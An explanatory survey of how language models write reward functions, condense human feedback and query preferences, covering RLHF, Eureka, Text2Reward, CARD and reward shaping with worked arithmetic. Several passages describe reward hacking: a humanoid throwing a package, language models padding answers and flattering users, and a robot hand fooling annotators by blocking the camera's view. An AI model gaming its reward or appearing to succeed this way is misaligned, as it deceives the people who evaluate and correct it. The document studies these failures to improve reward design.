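# Using language models to write reward functions, summarise human feedback and ask about preferences

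## Rewards, human feedback and what a language model adds

Reinforcement learning trains a machine by trial and error. The machine acts, a rule called the reward function gives the result a number (the reward), and a training algorithm adjusts the machine to make high-reward actions more likely. Engineers use this method to train robots and game-playing programs, and in the later stages of training the large language models behind chatbots. A programmer can write the reward function by hand, or a second program can learn it from human judgements. Language models now help with both by writing reward functions, summarising what people say about a machine's behaviour, and asking people what they want.

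### How a reward trains a policy

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) explains the basic vocabulary with a thermostat that should keep a room at 70°F. The *state* is the current temperature. The *action* is to turn the heater on or off. The *reward* is 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. The *policy* is the rule that maps each state to a probability for each possible action. At first the policy switches the heater on and off at random, and the temperature fluctuates. Over many attempts the algorithm finds that heating the room when it is cold and leaving the heater off when it is warm brings more reward, and the policy settles on that behaviour.

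The algorithm maximises the total reward over a whole attempt, usually with later rewards counting for less:

total = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives ten steps from now adds about 0.35 to the total. When the policy is a language model, the state is the prompt, the action is the complete answer, and the reward is usually a single number for that answer, with no discounting.

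A *sparse* reward registers only success or failure, while a *dense* one gives credit for progress. *Exploration by Random Reward Perturbation* (2025) gives both versions for the same simulated four-legged robot. In the sparse version, the robot earns 1 for getting more than 5 units along a line. In the dense version, it earns reward in proportion to the distance it has covered. An untrained robot that flails near its starting point always earns zero under the sparse version, so the algorithm has no basis for favouring some movements over others.

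The choice between sparse and dense rewards can make a large difference to a policy's final performance, but it doesn't always. In *RDA*, Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) trained policies on twelve simulated tabletop tasks. The policies succeeded 17% of the time with only a success signal as reward and 74% with hand-written dense rewards. In *Autonomous Diffractometry Enabled by Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2026), where the policy turns a sample to a target orientation, the sparse reward slowed training but led to the same final performance.

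Dense rewards have a drawback too, because someone has to define progress. A wrong estimate of progress can steer the policy towards situations that look like success but aren't, as *Harnessing VLM in Embodied RL* (2026) warns. A common compromise, which *DenseReward* (2026) uses for a robot arm, is to keep the success signal as the basis of the reward and add a progress signal of comparable size.

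### Why rewards are hard to write

A household robot's owner might tell it to clear a table quickly but gently. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives a similar task, cleaning a table, as an example of a goal for which nobody knows how to construct a suitable reward.

Programmers have written rewards for simpler versions. In the "CleanTable" task of *VLMgineer* (2025), a robot pushes small cubes, which stand for dust, into a circle. The reward is the cubes' average progress towards the circle, on a scale from 0 to 1. *SLAC* (2025) has a robot push rubbish into a tray and rewards it for looking at the rubbish, moving towards it and getting it into the tray. Neither reward has a term for how roughly the robot handles the objects. This hardly matters for dust and rubbish, but a programmer who reuses either formula for wine glasses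 may not notice the omission until something breaks.

So the programmer needs a formula for "gently". Huang, Zambelli and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Gentle Object Manipulation with Curiosity-Driven Deep Reinforcement Learning*, define the impact at time t as

mₜ = max(0, fₜ₊₁ − fₜ)

where f is the force on a touch sensor. The formula penalises *increases* in force. A robot that has to push a heavy object with 20 newtons may do so, but it should build up to 20 over several seconds instead of jumping there in a fraction of one. This is a sensible reading of the word, though it is only one reading. Huang and colleagues themselves mention total force and motor torque as other things one might keep low.

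Adding the impact penalty caused a new problem. A simulated robot hand had to press a block with more than 5 newtons of force. With the task reward alone, it learned quickly but hit the block hard. With the penalty added, it learned to touch nothing, because it incurred the penalty before it had earned any reward for pressing. Huang and colleagues solved this by adding a third term, a bonus for contacts whose penalty the robot had predicted badly, which led the hand to touch the block again, lightly.

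The reward must then set how much "quickly" counts relative to "gently". Suppose the reward is the fraction of the table cleared, minus 0.01 per second, minus w times the total impact. A rough robot that clears everything in 10 seconds with an impact of 8 scores 0.9 − 8w. A careful one that takes 40 seconds with an impact of 1 scores 0.6 − w. The careful robot scores higher only if w is above about 0.043. If w is above 1, it scores lower than a robot that stands still for the 40 seconds, which gets −0.4. The owner's sentence doesn't give a value for w, and the experiment with the block suggests that training may not find the careful behaviour even if w is in the right range. In practice people tune such numbers by hand, which Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Survey on Large Language Model-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning*, describe as massive manual trial and error.

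When the reward formula doesn't match the designer's intention, training tends to produce *reward hacking*, which is behaviour that earns high reward without doing what the designer meant to encourage. In one task that Lee and colleagues studied, a simulated humanoid was supposed to walk up to a package and push it gently to a target. The humanoid was trained on reward code from Eureka, an earlier system in which a language model writes the reward, and it threw the package to the target instead. The simulator counted this as a success.

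(A neighbouring term is specification gaming, which covers any case of meeting the letter of an objective and missing its point. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) keeps "reward hacking" for exploits of the reward or the measuring mechanism itself.)

Language models also learn to exploit imperfect rewards. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) lists padded answers and flattery of the user among the results. Some evidence suggests that reinforcement learning makes exploitation more common. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, reports exploit rates on one tool-use benchmark of 0.6% for the language model DeepSeek-V3 and 13.9% for a variant with further reinforcement learning. The comparison covers only one model family under one protocol, and the survey treats it as only suggestive.

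### Learning the reward from choices

People may recognise good behaviour even when nobody can write a formula for it. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) builds on this. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) divides RLHF into collecting feedback, fitting a *reward model* to it, and training the policy against the reward model.

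In the version that Christiano and colleagues made popular, an annotator (a person who gives feedback) watches two clips of the robot, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one. The annotator may also call them equal or decline to compare them. A neural network, the reward model, gives each clip a score r. The Bradley–Terry model, a much older piece of statistics, converts two scores into the probability of a choice:

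P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b))))

If clip a scores 2 and clip b scores 1, the difference is 1, exp(−1) is about 0.37, and the probability that a person prefers clip a is 1/1.37, or 73%. Equal scores give 50%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. The formula uses only the difference, so scores of 102 and 101 also give 73%, and a score of 2 can be interpreted only by comparing it with another score.

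Training uses the formula to infer scores from the annotator's choices. For each recorded choice, the algorithm computes a loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the clip the annotator picked. In the example, this loss is 0.31 if the annotator picked a and 1.31 if the annotator picked b. The algorithm then adjusts the scores to minimise the sum of these losses. Annotators make mistakes, so Christiano and colleagues also assumed that one choice in ten is random. The policy trains on the resulting scores while the annotator compares new clips and the reward model keeps updating.

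They used 900 such choices, made in under an hour, to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, a behaviour for which they had no obvious formula. The basic loop is still in use. In *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026), a simulated arm learns this way from the choices of a vision-language model (a language model that also takes images) instead of a person's. Lambert describes RLHF for chatbots as one part of a longer process that also includes imitating example answers and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable solutions.

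A choice between two clips records what the annotator preferred but not why. Suppose one clip shows the robot carrying a single glass slowly to the sink, the other shows it sweeping three plates into a tub, and the annotator picks the first. They may have liked the slowness, the quiet, the handling of one item at a time, or that particular glass, and the label would be the same in each case. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, calls a reward model a proxy that has to infer one numerical explanation from many comparisons, and advises testing it on comparisons not used in training and on the behaviour it produces. More labels help only when the clips distinguish between the possible reasons. If every slow clip is also quiet, ten thousand choices won't show whether people care about slowness or quiet.

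Annotators also can't judge what they can't see. Christiano and colleagues removed the penalties for large motor torques from their robot tasks because torque is invisible to a person watching a video. Anyone who tries to teach "gently" from clips will have the same problem, because a firm grip and a crushing one may look alike. Casper and colleagues describe a case where annotators judged a robot hand from flat images, and the hand learned to move between the viewer and the object so that it seemed to be reaching for the object.

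### Where the language model comes in

A language model can use what people express in words, which a formula or a click leaves out. It can write reward functions, summarise human feedback and ask people about their preferences, each at a different point in training.

A language model can write the scoring code. An engineer gives it the owner's instruction and a list of the quantities that the simulator exposes, such as positions, speeds and contact forces, and it writes a program much like the formula with w above. The program is written before training starts, then replaces the hand-written reward and scores every step. When the behaviour is a piece of text and no simulator can measure it, the language model can instead write a rubric, which is a list of criteria that a second language model uses to check the text.

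A language model can also condense people's comments. After a first round of training, the family watches the robot and complains that it bangs the plates, takes too long over the forks, and drags things across the wood. The language model turns this into a short list of changes (a lower limit on impact for crockery, no such limit for cutlery, a penalty for dragging), which go into the reward before the next round. It can also draft general principles that account for the choices of many people.

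Lee and colleagues provide some evidence that words convey more than numbers here, although in their system a model wrote the comments. Given videos of the humanoid with the package, the model wrote that the robot was pushing with its torso and that its hands were barely in contact. The system then rewrote the reward code to reward forward motion only while both hands touched the package. Across two test tasks, adding such written analyses raised a score for following the instruction from 0.35 to 0.82. A language model also produced that score, so part of the gain may reflect agreement between models. But the success rate measured by the simulators' own checks, which don't depend on a judge, also rose from 55% to 83%.

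A language model can also ask what a word in an instruction means, such as whether "gently" means that nothing breaks or that nobody hears it. It should ask before anyone writes the reward, or during training when two reasonable readings would reward different behaviour. The answer goes into the instruction and from there into the code or the reward model. An earlier system by Christiano and colleagues also chose its questions automatically, sending annotators the pairs of clips on which several reward models disagreed most. This was a crude method which, by their own account, made results worse on some tasks, and the system only asked which of two clips was better.

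### What the person wants, says and gets measured on

Suppose the owner doesn't want her glasses broken or her toddler woken, so she tells the robot to work "quickly but gently". The reward measures increases in force at the robot's fingertips. A robot that grips every fork softly and then drops it into a metal drawer scores well and has arguably followed her instruction, but the noise wakes the toddler.

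What the owner wants, what she says and what the reward measures can each be at fault. What she wants may be unsettled. After a week of watching a very slow robot, she may decide that she cares about speed more than she thought. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, point out that the mathematics of reinforcement learning assumes a reward that returns a fixed value for a given state and action, while human preferences drift with experience. What she says may be incomplete, or, if she is picking between clips, she may approve of something that only looks right. And the reward may measure the wrong thing even when the instruction was clear, as with the humanoid and its package.

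The distinction matters because each problem needs a different fix. Better code doesn't fix a vague instruction. An accurate summary of the family's comments still leaves out whatever the family couldn't see. A question helps only if the owner knows the answer, and she may not know it until the robot has dropped a fork. A language model also adds a new source of error at each point. It may interpret "gently" by its most common meaning in the training text and produce code that runs but has no term for noise. If the policy then trains hard on a reward with such a mistake, the measured reward can keep rising while the behaviour gets worse, which researchers call overoptimisation.

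## Writing reward functions as program code

Most research on machine-written reward code uses simulated robots. In simulation, researchers can train a policy on a proposed reward within hours and measure how well the policy does the job, so they can try many rewards without breaking anything.

### The reward design problem

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, treat reward writing as a search. A designer has a description of what the robot should do, an environment, a training algorithm and a task metric, which is a separate measure of success. Among all possible rewards R, the designer wants the one that maximises

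F(A(R))

where A(R) is the policy that the algorithm produces when it trains on R, and F is the task metric. This is the *reward design problem*. When a language model does the designing, R is a piece of code and the description is usually a sentence or two of text.

Task metrics tend to be simple. In Eureka's tests, the metric for opening a cabinet is 1 if the cabinet has opened past a set point and 0 otherwise. For a robot that balances a ball on a table top, the metric is how long the ball stays on. The cabinet metric is a sparse reward that doesn't indicate which intermediate steps, such as reaching for the handle, deserve credit, so a designer will usually want a dense reward for training.

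Reading the code isn't enough to judge a reward either, because F scores a policy, and getting a policy takes a training run. The same reward can also work well under one set of training parameters and badly under another. In a survey that Ma and colleagues cite, 92% of the reinforcement learning researchers and practitioners polled designed rewards by trial and error, and 89% considered their rewards suboptimal.

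The definition takes the task metric as given, so the result depends heavily on which metric is chosen. If the metric for the table-clearing robot is the number of objects it has removed after a minute, a perfect search will find the reward that makes the robot remove the most objects, even if glasses get broken. The humanoid that threw its package was an example of this problem.

### From templates to free code

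In the first systems of this kind, the main difference was how much of the reward the language model could write.

Yu, Gileadi and colleagues (2023), in *Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis*, gave the model (OpenAI's GPT-4) little freedom. A first prompt asks it to fill in a form that describes the motion. The form for a four-legged robot has blanks for the height and tilt of the torso, the heading, the speed, and the position and stepping rhythm of each foot. A second prompt asks the model to turn the completed form into calls to a fixed set of functions, and forbids it to invent new ones. Each function sets the target for a reward term that the researchers wrote in advance. The reward adds up the squared distances from the targets:

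reward = −Σ wᵢ (xᵢ − targetᵢ)²

Suppose the user asks the robot to stand on its hind legs. According to the prompt, the torso is about 0.3 metres high when the robot stands on four feet and 0.65 metres high when it stands upright, so the model should set the height target to 0.65. A robot still on all fours is 0.35 metres short, which gives a loss of 0.12 with the default weight of 1. The tilt target is 90 degrees, or 1.57 radians, and with its default weight of 0.6 it adds a loss of 1.48. Both losses shrink to zero as the robot stands up.

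Yu and colleagues passed this reward to a planner rather than training a policy on it. The planner works out a short sequence of movements with high predicted reward, carries out the first one and plans again. The user sees the result at once and can correct it.

The system reliably handled 90% of 17 simulated tasks, nine for the four-legged robot and eight for an arm with a human-like hand. A comparison system, in which the model combined ready-made movements, handled 50%. The form helped because, for the hand, its first line requires the model to state where the palm should go. When Yu and colleagues removed the form and asked for an open drawer, the model often wrote a reward for the drawer being open but left out bringing the hand to the handle.

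With this design, the reward can express only what the preset terms cover. For the hand, the terms cover the distance between two objects, an object's orientation and height, and how far a drawer or tap is open. None of them measures force or speed, so the reward can't reflect the owner's word "gently". Yu and colleagues ran into this problem when they moved to a real arm. The planner had found movements too fast for the hardware, and they had to add a term for steady motion by hand. They also list as limitations that someone has to write a form for each type of robot, that the terms can't change over the course of a task, and that motions such as walking gracefully are hard to describe in words.

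*Text2Reward* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) has GPT-4 write the whole reward function. An expert outlines the environment in Python classes, which specify, for example, that the robot has a gripper and the gripper has a position. The prompt contains this outline, the instruction and some mathematical helper functions. It can also include verified reward code for the library instruction most similar to the new one. The system runs the code that GPT-4 returns and sends any error message back for repair. This step reduced the share of faulty programs from 10% to nearly zero, although it catches only code that crashes.

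Free-form code can divide a task into stages. If a robot has to pick up a cube, for example, the program can reward reaching until the gripper holds the cube and lifting after that. GPT-4 wrote staged rewards like this when the prompt included an example. Without one, it tended to add the rewards for all the stages together, which usually trained worse policies.

Xie and colleagues tested the rewards with reinforcement learning on 17 simulated manipulation tasks. On 13 of them, the generated code did about as well as the expert-written reward or better. They also adapted the preset terms of Language to Rewards to the same setting, and on one of the two benchmarks these worked for only two tasks. The preset terms represent each object as a single point, which is a poor description of objects with complex shapes, such as office chairs.

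The generated code also left things out, and Xie and colleagues describe two such omissions in rewards for opening a door. Learning was slower when the code had no term for the change in the door's position, but faster when it lacked the expert's last stage, in which the robot steadies the door. Without that stage, the policy finished the task in a slightly different way. This was an improvement as measured by the success rate, but it might not be for someone who wanted the door to stop swinging.

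Ma and colleagues removed the outline and the examples as well. In Eureka, a script copies the part of the simulator's source code that lists what the robot can observe, leaving out any expert reward that comes with the benchmark. The prompt adds the task description and general tips on writing rewards. GPT-4 can use any variable it finds in the code. If the table-clearing robot's simulator records fingertip forces, for example, the model could write a penalty on sudden impacts without anyone having prepared one. But the reward can't account for noise, whatever the instruction, if the simulator doesn't compute sound.

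### How Eureka searches

One run of Eureka has five rounds. In each round, GPT-4 writes 16 candidate rewards independently from the same prompt. Some crash, but it is unlikely that all 16 do. If each candidate had only a 30% chance of running, the chance that all 16 crashed would be 0.7¹⁶, or about 0.3%. Ma and colleagues got at least one working candidate in the first round for every environment.

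The system trains one policy on each working candidate and scores it with the task metric. The highest-scoring candidate goes into the next prompt, together with a report on how its training went, and GPT-4 writes 16 new versions of it, which may change a constant, rewrite a term or add a new one. The prompt includes only the latest winner and its report, not those from earlier rounds. At the end, the system keeps the best candidate from any round.

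A search like this can get stuck improving a poor first idea, so Ma and colleagues ran it five times from scratch for each task. That makes 5 × 5 × 16 = 400 candidates per task. They then used the best reward function to train five more policies and reported their average performance. Each of the five runs took less than a day on a machine with eight A100 graphics processors, because the simulator runs many copies of the robot in parallel.

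A single score doesn't show which part of a reward is at fault, so the model gets a more detailed report. Each candidate reward function must return its individual components as well as their total. During training, the system records the average value of each component at regular intervals, along with the task metric and the length of the attempts. It inserts these numbers into a fixed text that includes some rules of thumb. The model should rewrite the whole function if success stays near zero; rescale, rewrite or drop a component that hardly changes during training; and bring a component into a proper range if it is much larger than the others.

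In one example, a simulated humanoid had to run as fast as possible. The reward's two components were the exponential of the robot's speed and the exponential of its torso height. The report showed the speed component rising from about 1 to 204 during training, while the height component stayed at about 3.3. GPT-4 concluded that height had little effect. It divided the speed by 5 and the height by 10 before taking the exponentials, which made the components similar in size by turning 204 into 2.9 and 3.3 into 1.1. It also added a penalty for energetic movements. The task metric rose from 3.79 to 4.37.

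Selecting rewards by the task metric can also make up for a bad task description. Ma and colleagues copied many of their descriptions from the benchmarks, including the mistakes. For DoorOpenInward, the described goal is to close an opened door, but the metric appears to require the door to be open. Selection would therefore favour a reward that got the door open over one that followed the description.

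### Results with GPT-4

Ma and colleagues used the March 2023 version of GPT-4, so their results show what was possible at that time. They tested Eureka on 29 simulated tasks. Nine came with the simulator Isaac Gym, and 20 came from Dexterity, a benchmark for pairs of robot hands. They compared Eureka's rewards with the expert rewards included in the benchmarks, which were written by the researchers who designed the tasks.

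Because the task metrics have different units, Ma and colleagues converted them to a *human-normalised score*:

(candidate − sparse) / |human − sparse|

Here "candidate" is the metric value a policy reaches when trained with the generated reward, "human" is the value with the expert reward, and "sparse" is the value with the task metric alone as the reward. If sparse training reaches 2 and the expert reward reaches 6, a generated reward that reaches 8 scores (8 − 2)/(6 − 2) = 1.5, one that reaches 6 scores 1, and one that reaches 2 scores 0.

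The score becomes very large when the expert reward is barely better than sparse training. If the expert reward reached only 2.1 in this example, the same 8 would score 60. One of Eureka's rewards for the cabinet task scored 11.98. Ma and colleagues limited each task's score to between 0 and 3 to stop such cases from dominating the average.

With this limit, the Eureka paper reports an average improvement of 52% over the expert rewards, and better results on 83% of the tasks. The second figure probably includes some ties, because 83% matches the 24 of 29 tasks on which Eureka "exceeds or performs on par" with the experts in the detailed results (all nine Isaac tasks and 15 of the 20 Dexterity tasks).

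The comparison favoured the experts in that the training parameters had been tuned for their rewards. But Eureka could choose among up to 400 candidates using the same metric that decided the final comparison, while the expert reward was used unchanged. GPT-4's first drafts were on average worse than the expert rewards, and it took several rounds to overtake them. So the results support the claim that GPT-4 combined with a large search with a reliable metric can beat an expert's reward, but they don't show that the model understands reward design better than the expert does.

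Two further experiments suggest that the gains from rewriting did not come only from making more attempts. Ma and colleagues found that two ordinary rounds of 16 drafts did better on both benchmarks than the best of 32 first drafts from GPT-4. They also removed the individual components from the report, leaving only the values of the task metric. This lowered the average normalised score on the Isaac tasks by 28.6%, with the largest losses on the more complex robots.

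Eureka can also start from a reward written by an expert. In one Dexterity task, two robot hands pour from a kettle into a bucket. Policies trained on the expert's reward succeeded 11% of the time, which rose to 91% after one round of rewriting by Eureka. Ma and colleagues hypothesise, plausibly, that people know which quantities matter for a task but are worse at combining them into a reward.

Eureka trained a simulated hand to spin a pen in two stages. It wrote a reward for turning the pen to a target orientation, and first trained a policy on random targets. It then trained that policy further with the same reward on a fixed sequence of orientations, after which the hand could spin the pen many times in a row. A policy that skipped the first stage couldn't complete one turn.

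Ma and colleagues also checked whether GPT-4 was just reproducing the expert rewards. They measured the correlation between the generated and expert rewards in situations that came up during training on the Isaac tasks. Most of the generated rewards correlated only weakly with the expert ones, even when they led to better policies. The correlations were lower on harder tasks, and a few were negative. Ma and colleagues take this as a sign that Eureka can discover new principles of reward design that go against human intuition.

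At least one of the examples has a less flattering explanation. It is a reward for a task in which a robot hand has to turn an object to a target orientation. It has a correlation of −0.26 with the expert reward and a human-normalised score of 1.45. The code represents an orientation as four numbers (a quaternion), and reversing the sign of all four gives the same orientation. The code multiplies each of the object's numbers by the corresponding number for the target and adds the products. The sum, d, is 1 or −1 when the object is at the target orientation and 0 when it is half a turn away.

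The code treats d as a distance, although it is closer to a measure of similarity. It takes the smaller of d and 1 − d, and computes the orientation reward as exp(−0.5 × that value). The reward is 1 at the target if d is 1, but it is also 1 when the object is half a turn away. The highest value, 1.65, occurs when d is −1, which is the target orientation with its signs reversed. The reward is therefore highest at the correct orientation, but this looks like a lucky mistake. Someone who read the code without testing it might well have rejected it.

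### A penalty that fades at high speed

The main text of *Eureka* contains another reward for turning an object in a robot hand, with the edits that GPT-4 made to it. The final version is

total = 0.5 × rotation reward + 0.3 × distance reward − 0.2 × angular velocity penalty

Angular velocity is the speed at which the object spins. From its name, one would expect the last term to punish fast spinning. In the printed code, the penalty at speed v is

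penalty = exp(−5 × (v − 0.5)) if v is above 0.5, and 0 otherwise

The exponent is negative, so the penalty shrinks as speed increases. The values below come from putting speeds into this formula and are not results from the paper.

| Speed of spin | Penalty | Amount subtracted from the total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or less | 0 | 0 |
| 0.51 | 0.95 | 0.19 |
| 0.6 | 0.61 | 0.12 |
| 1 | 0.08 | 0.016 |
| 2 | 0.0006 | 0.0001 |

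An object spinning at 2 incurs about a thousandth of the penalty of one spinning at 0.6. If a policy spins the object just above the 0.5 threshold, it can reduce its penalty by slowing the object below the threshold or by spinning it faster. If the aim was to discourage fast spinning, the formula should have been 1 − exp(−5 × (v − 0.5)), which gives 0.39 at a speed of 0.6 and more than 0.99 at a speed of 2.

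The same formula also appears in an appendix to the paper, in a log of the model's answers for the same kind of task, so it isn't just a misprint in one figure. The version in the log has a threshold of 5 and a factor of 10 in the exponent, and GPT-4's output describes it as an added penalty for large angular velocities. The task metric then rose from 9.29 to 10.43.

The candidate scored better despite its faulty penalty. In the version from the log, the penalty is already down to 0.007 at a speed of 5.5, so it affects only a narrow band of speeds and may have done little. A score difference of this size could also be partly chance, because the system trained only one policy per candidate during the search. The search kept the candidate because of its score, and nothing in the procedure checks whether a term does what its name suggests.

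The component report can hide the mistake. If the hand learns to spin the object very fast, the report will show an angular velocity penalty close to zero, and anyone who relies on the term's name, including the language model in the next round, will conclude that the object is turning slowly. Similarly, the owner of the table-clearing robot can't safely assume that a term called "impact penalty" penalises impacts without calculating it for a few sample values or watching the robot.

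### What later systems change

One response to such errors is to build the reward so that a badly written part can't change the goal. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models*, ask the model (GPT-4o) for a measure of progress instead of a complete reward. The model first divides the task into short subtasks, such as "move to object" and "grasp object". It then writes one function that works out from the robot's current state which subtask it is on, and another, Φ, that expresses overall progress as a number. All of this comes from a single answer. The reward for each step is

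reward = γ Φ(next state) − Φ(current state) + bonus for success

where γ is the discount factor. The policy also receives the name of the current subtask as an extra input.

The robot earns reward for changes in progress. Leaving out the discount, a robot that moves from 0.2 to 0.5 gains 0.3 and loses it again if it goes back to 0.2, so it can't collect reward by going back and forth. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that, in general, adding such a term doesn't change which policies are optimal. If GPT-4 writes a poor progress function, training may be slow, but the best policy under this reward is still the best policy for the success bonus.

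Zhang and colleagues tested a variant without this protection, using the progress number itself as the reward. The success rate rose and then fell, while the total reward kept increasing. They explain that some failed attempts received high reward. For instance, a robot that hovers at a progress of 0.9 for 100 steps would collect 90 points, which may be more than it would get for finishing quickly.

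On two of the harder tasks, pulling an object out of a hole and lifting a peg upright, Zhang and colleagues' method succeeded almost every time, while the methods they compared it with succeeded less than 15% of the time. Those methods included rewards from Text2Reward but not Eureka. The progress reward seems to matter more than the subtask names. When they kept the names but replaced the progress reward with an expert-written one, performance dropped significantly. Removing the names instead made policies learn more slowly and do worse on tasks they hadn't trained on.

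The theorem also limits what the language model can contribute. The optimal policies depend only on the success bonus, so anything the success condition leaves out has no effect on them. If "success" means an empty table, GPT-4 could carefully specify gentle handling in the progress function without changing which policies are best. Someone has to write the owner's "gently" into the success condition.

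Cardenoso and Caarls (2025), in *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks*, use language models to evaluate reward functions as well as write them. Their system, LEARN-Opt, takes a plain-language description of the robot and its goal, and needs neither the simulator's source code nor a task metric. A language model writes candidate rewards, and the system trains a policy on each. Language models then turn the goal into performance measures, apply them to the recorded movements and rank the candidates. Cardenoso and Caarls report that LEARN-Opt matches or beats Eureka while requiring less prior knowledge.

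This could help where the existing metric is crude. A measure derived from the words "push gently" might include contact between the hands and the package, which the simulator's own check for the humanoid left out. But when a language model writes both the reward and the measure from the same description, it can make the same mistake in both. If it interprets "gently" as "slowly" each time, the ranking will favour a robot that moves slowly but drops forks into a metal drawer, and the scores won't show the mistake. The earlier system by Lee and colleagues, in which a model comments on videos of the robot, at least uses evidence of what the robot did. A person, or a test from another source, still has to check the result.

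Cardenoso and Caarls also found that generated rewards vary a lot in quality. The average candidate fails, so good results depend on running the search several times and picking the best. With enough attempts, cheaper language models produced rewards as good as those of larger ones. This fits with Eureka's use of five fresh starts. Judging what a model can do, or what it usually writes, therefore takes more than one sample.

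Making many attempts is expensive, so *A Large Language Model-Driven Reward Design Framework via Dynamic Feedback* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduces CARD, a system that aims to use fewer. CARD generates one candidate per round and improves it over two rounds, while a single Eureka run generates 16 candidates in each of five rounds. If a candidate crashes, CARD discards it and generates another. After training, the language model receives the history of each reward component, as in Eureka, plus step-by-step records of the attempts with the highest and lowest total reward. From the second round on, CARD also tests each new candidate on previously recorded attempts, and skips training if the candidate ranks too many failed attempts above successful ones.

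CARD's rewards roughly matched or beat expert-written ones on 10 of 12 simulated manipulation tasks, and were clearly better on three. Sun and colleagues achieved this with a small fraction of Eureka's queries, but on fairly standard tasks. It is less clear whether so few attempts would be enough for a task like pen spinning, given how much the quality of candidates varies.

Another way to reduce training time is to divide it unevenly among candidate rewards. Cardenoso and Caarls describe ORSO, a system that starts with a set of candidates and decides how to split limited training time between promising ones and ones it has hardly tried. ORSO uses a task metric to tell which candidates are promising, so the time saved depends on the metric being reliable early in training.

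## Testing a generated reward before and during training

Training a policy on every candidate reward is slow, so it helps to reject bad candidates early. The tests range from a trial run of the code, which takes seconds, to a full training run.

### Checks that need no training

The quickest test is to run the program on a few example states. Sun and colleagues measured how often generated rewards fail this test on their twelve manipulation tasks. The failure rate was 6% for the approach used in Language to Rewards, where the model only fills in preset terms; 12% for their own system, CARD; 17% for Eureka; and 48% for Text2Reward without examples or repairs. Text2Reward's failures often came from undefined variables or from code that ignored the template. CARD replaces faulty code instead of repairing it, because a repair may also change the reward's logic.

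Code that runs can still compute the wrong thing, and trying a few known values often shows this. Xu, Habib and colleagues (2026), in *MEDR*, had language models write rewards for treatment decisions in intensive care. Their printed example for dialysis has a term that should fall as a patient's organ-failure score rises from 0 (best) to 1 (worst). Above 0.05, the term is

exp(−(score − 0.05) / 10)

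The term ranges only from 0.91 for the worst possible score to 1 for the best, so it hardly responds to organ failure. A divisor of 10 would make more sense for the raw score, which runs into double figures. The program would also crash as printed because it uses an undefined variable, although the version that Xu and colleagues ran may have been different.

A more demanding test is to score recorded attempts whose outcome is known. Sun and colleagues call a reward *order-preserving* if every successful attempt scores higher than every failed one. In practice, they accept a reward if the successful attempt scores higher in more than 80% of these comparisons. They compare the average reward per step because attempts often end when they succeed, so a failed attempt could otherwise collect more reward by lasting longer.

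Averaging can hide a serious fault, however. Suppose a successful attempt earns 0.6 per step for 20 steps, and a failed one earns 0.3 per step for 100 steps. The reward passes the test because the successful attempt has the higher average. But the training algorithm maximises the total, which is 12 for the success and 30 for the failure. Even with a discount factor of 0.99, the totals are about 11 and 19, so a policy earns more by failing slowly. A designer should therefore compare totals as well as averages. One remedy is a large bonus for finishing, which GPT-4 added on a door-unlocking task after CARD gave it feedback about the ranking. The policy's success rate then rose significantly.

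A person's preferences might show whether a robot was gentle, which success labels can't. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) introduces a measure of how well a reward's ranking of behaviour agrees with a person's. Later work calls this measure the trajectory alignment coefficient. According to the 2025 paper, it can mislead designers if people's stated preferences don't reflect what they believe.

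A ranking test covers only recorded behaviour. If no earlier robot threw its package, the test can't show how the reward scores throwing. *The Perils Of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar problem for learned rewards. A reward model can have a low error on its data and still produce a bad policy, mainly because training moves the policy away from the situations in the data.

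### Potential-based shaping

The form of the reward can rule out some faults. Suppose a robot's hand starts 5 centimetres from a door handle, moves 1 centimetre per step, and earns +1 for each step closer but loses nothing for each step away. The hand earns 5 by going straight to the handle, but 50 by moving back and forth for 100 steps, because half of those steps bring it closer.

Potential-based shaping, the form that Zhang and colleagues' progress reward takes, prevents this by rewarding the change in a *potential* Φ, a number that expresses how promising a state is:

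F = γ Φ(next state) − Φ(current state)

Let Φ be minus the distance to the handle in centimetres, ignoring discounting for now (γ = 1). Moving from 5 centimetres to 4 earns −4 − (−5) = +1 and moving back earns −1, so the loop adds up to zero.

Over a whole attempt of T steps, the potentials in between cancel, which leaves

total shaping = γᵀ Φ(last state) − Φ(first state)

With γ = 0.9, the loop no longer adds up to exactly zero. The first step earns 1.4 and the second earns −0.5, discounted to −0.45, for a total of 0.95. But a hand that stays still at 5 centimetres for two steps also earns 0.95, so the loop still has no advantage.

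The theorem by Ng, Harada and Russell covers only which policies are optimal. Training may still fail to find an optimal policy, and any fault in the original reward remains, such as a success condition that accepts a thrown package.

The guarantee also requires the potential to be zero wherever an attempt ends. All policies start from the same states but may finish in different ones and after different numbers of steps. If the final potential isn't zero, the total reward also depends on where the robot stops and, with discounting, on when.

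Xu and colleagues deliberately gave up the guarantee. Their reward is the change in a "health potential", based on how close the patient's measurements are to healthy values, minus a penalty for treatment. It has no separate term for survival. They argue that survival alone is a poor guide to the quality of treatment, because a robust patient may survive bad decisions and a very sick one may die despite good care. But because there is no underlying reward for the shaping to preserve, the potential determines which policies are best.

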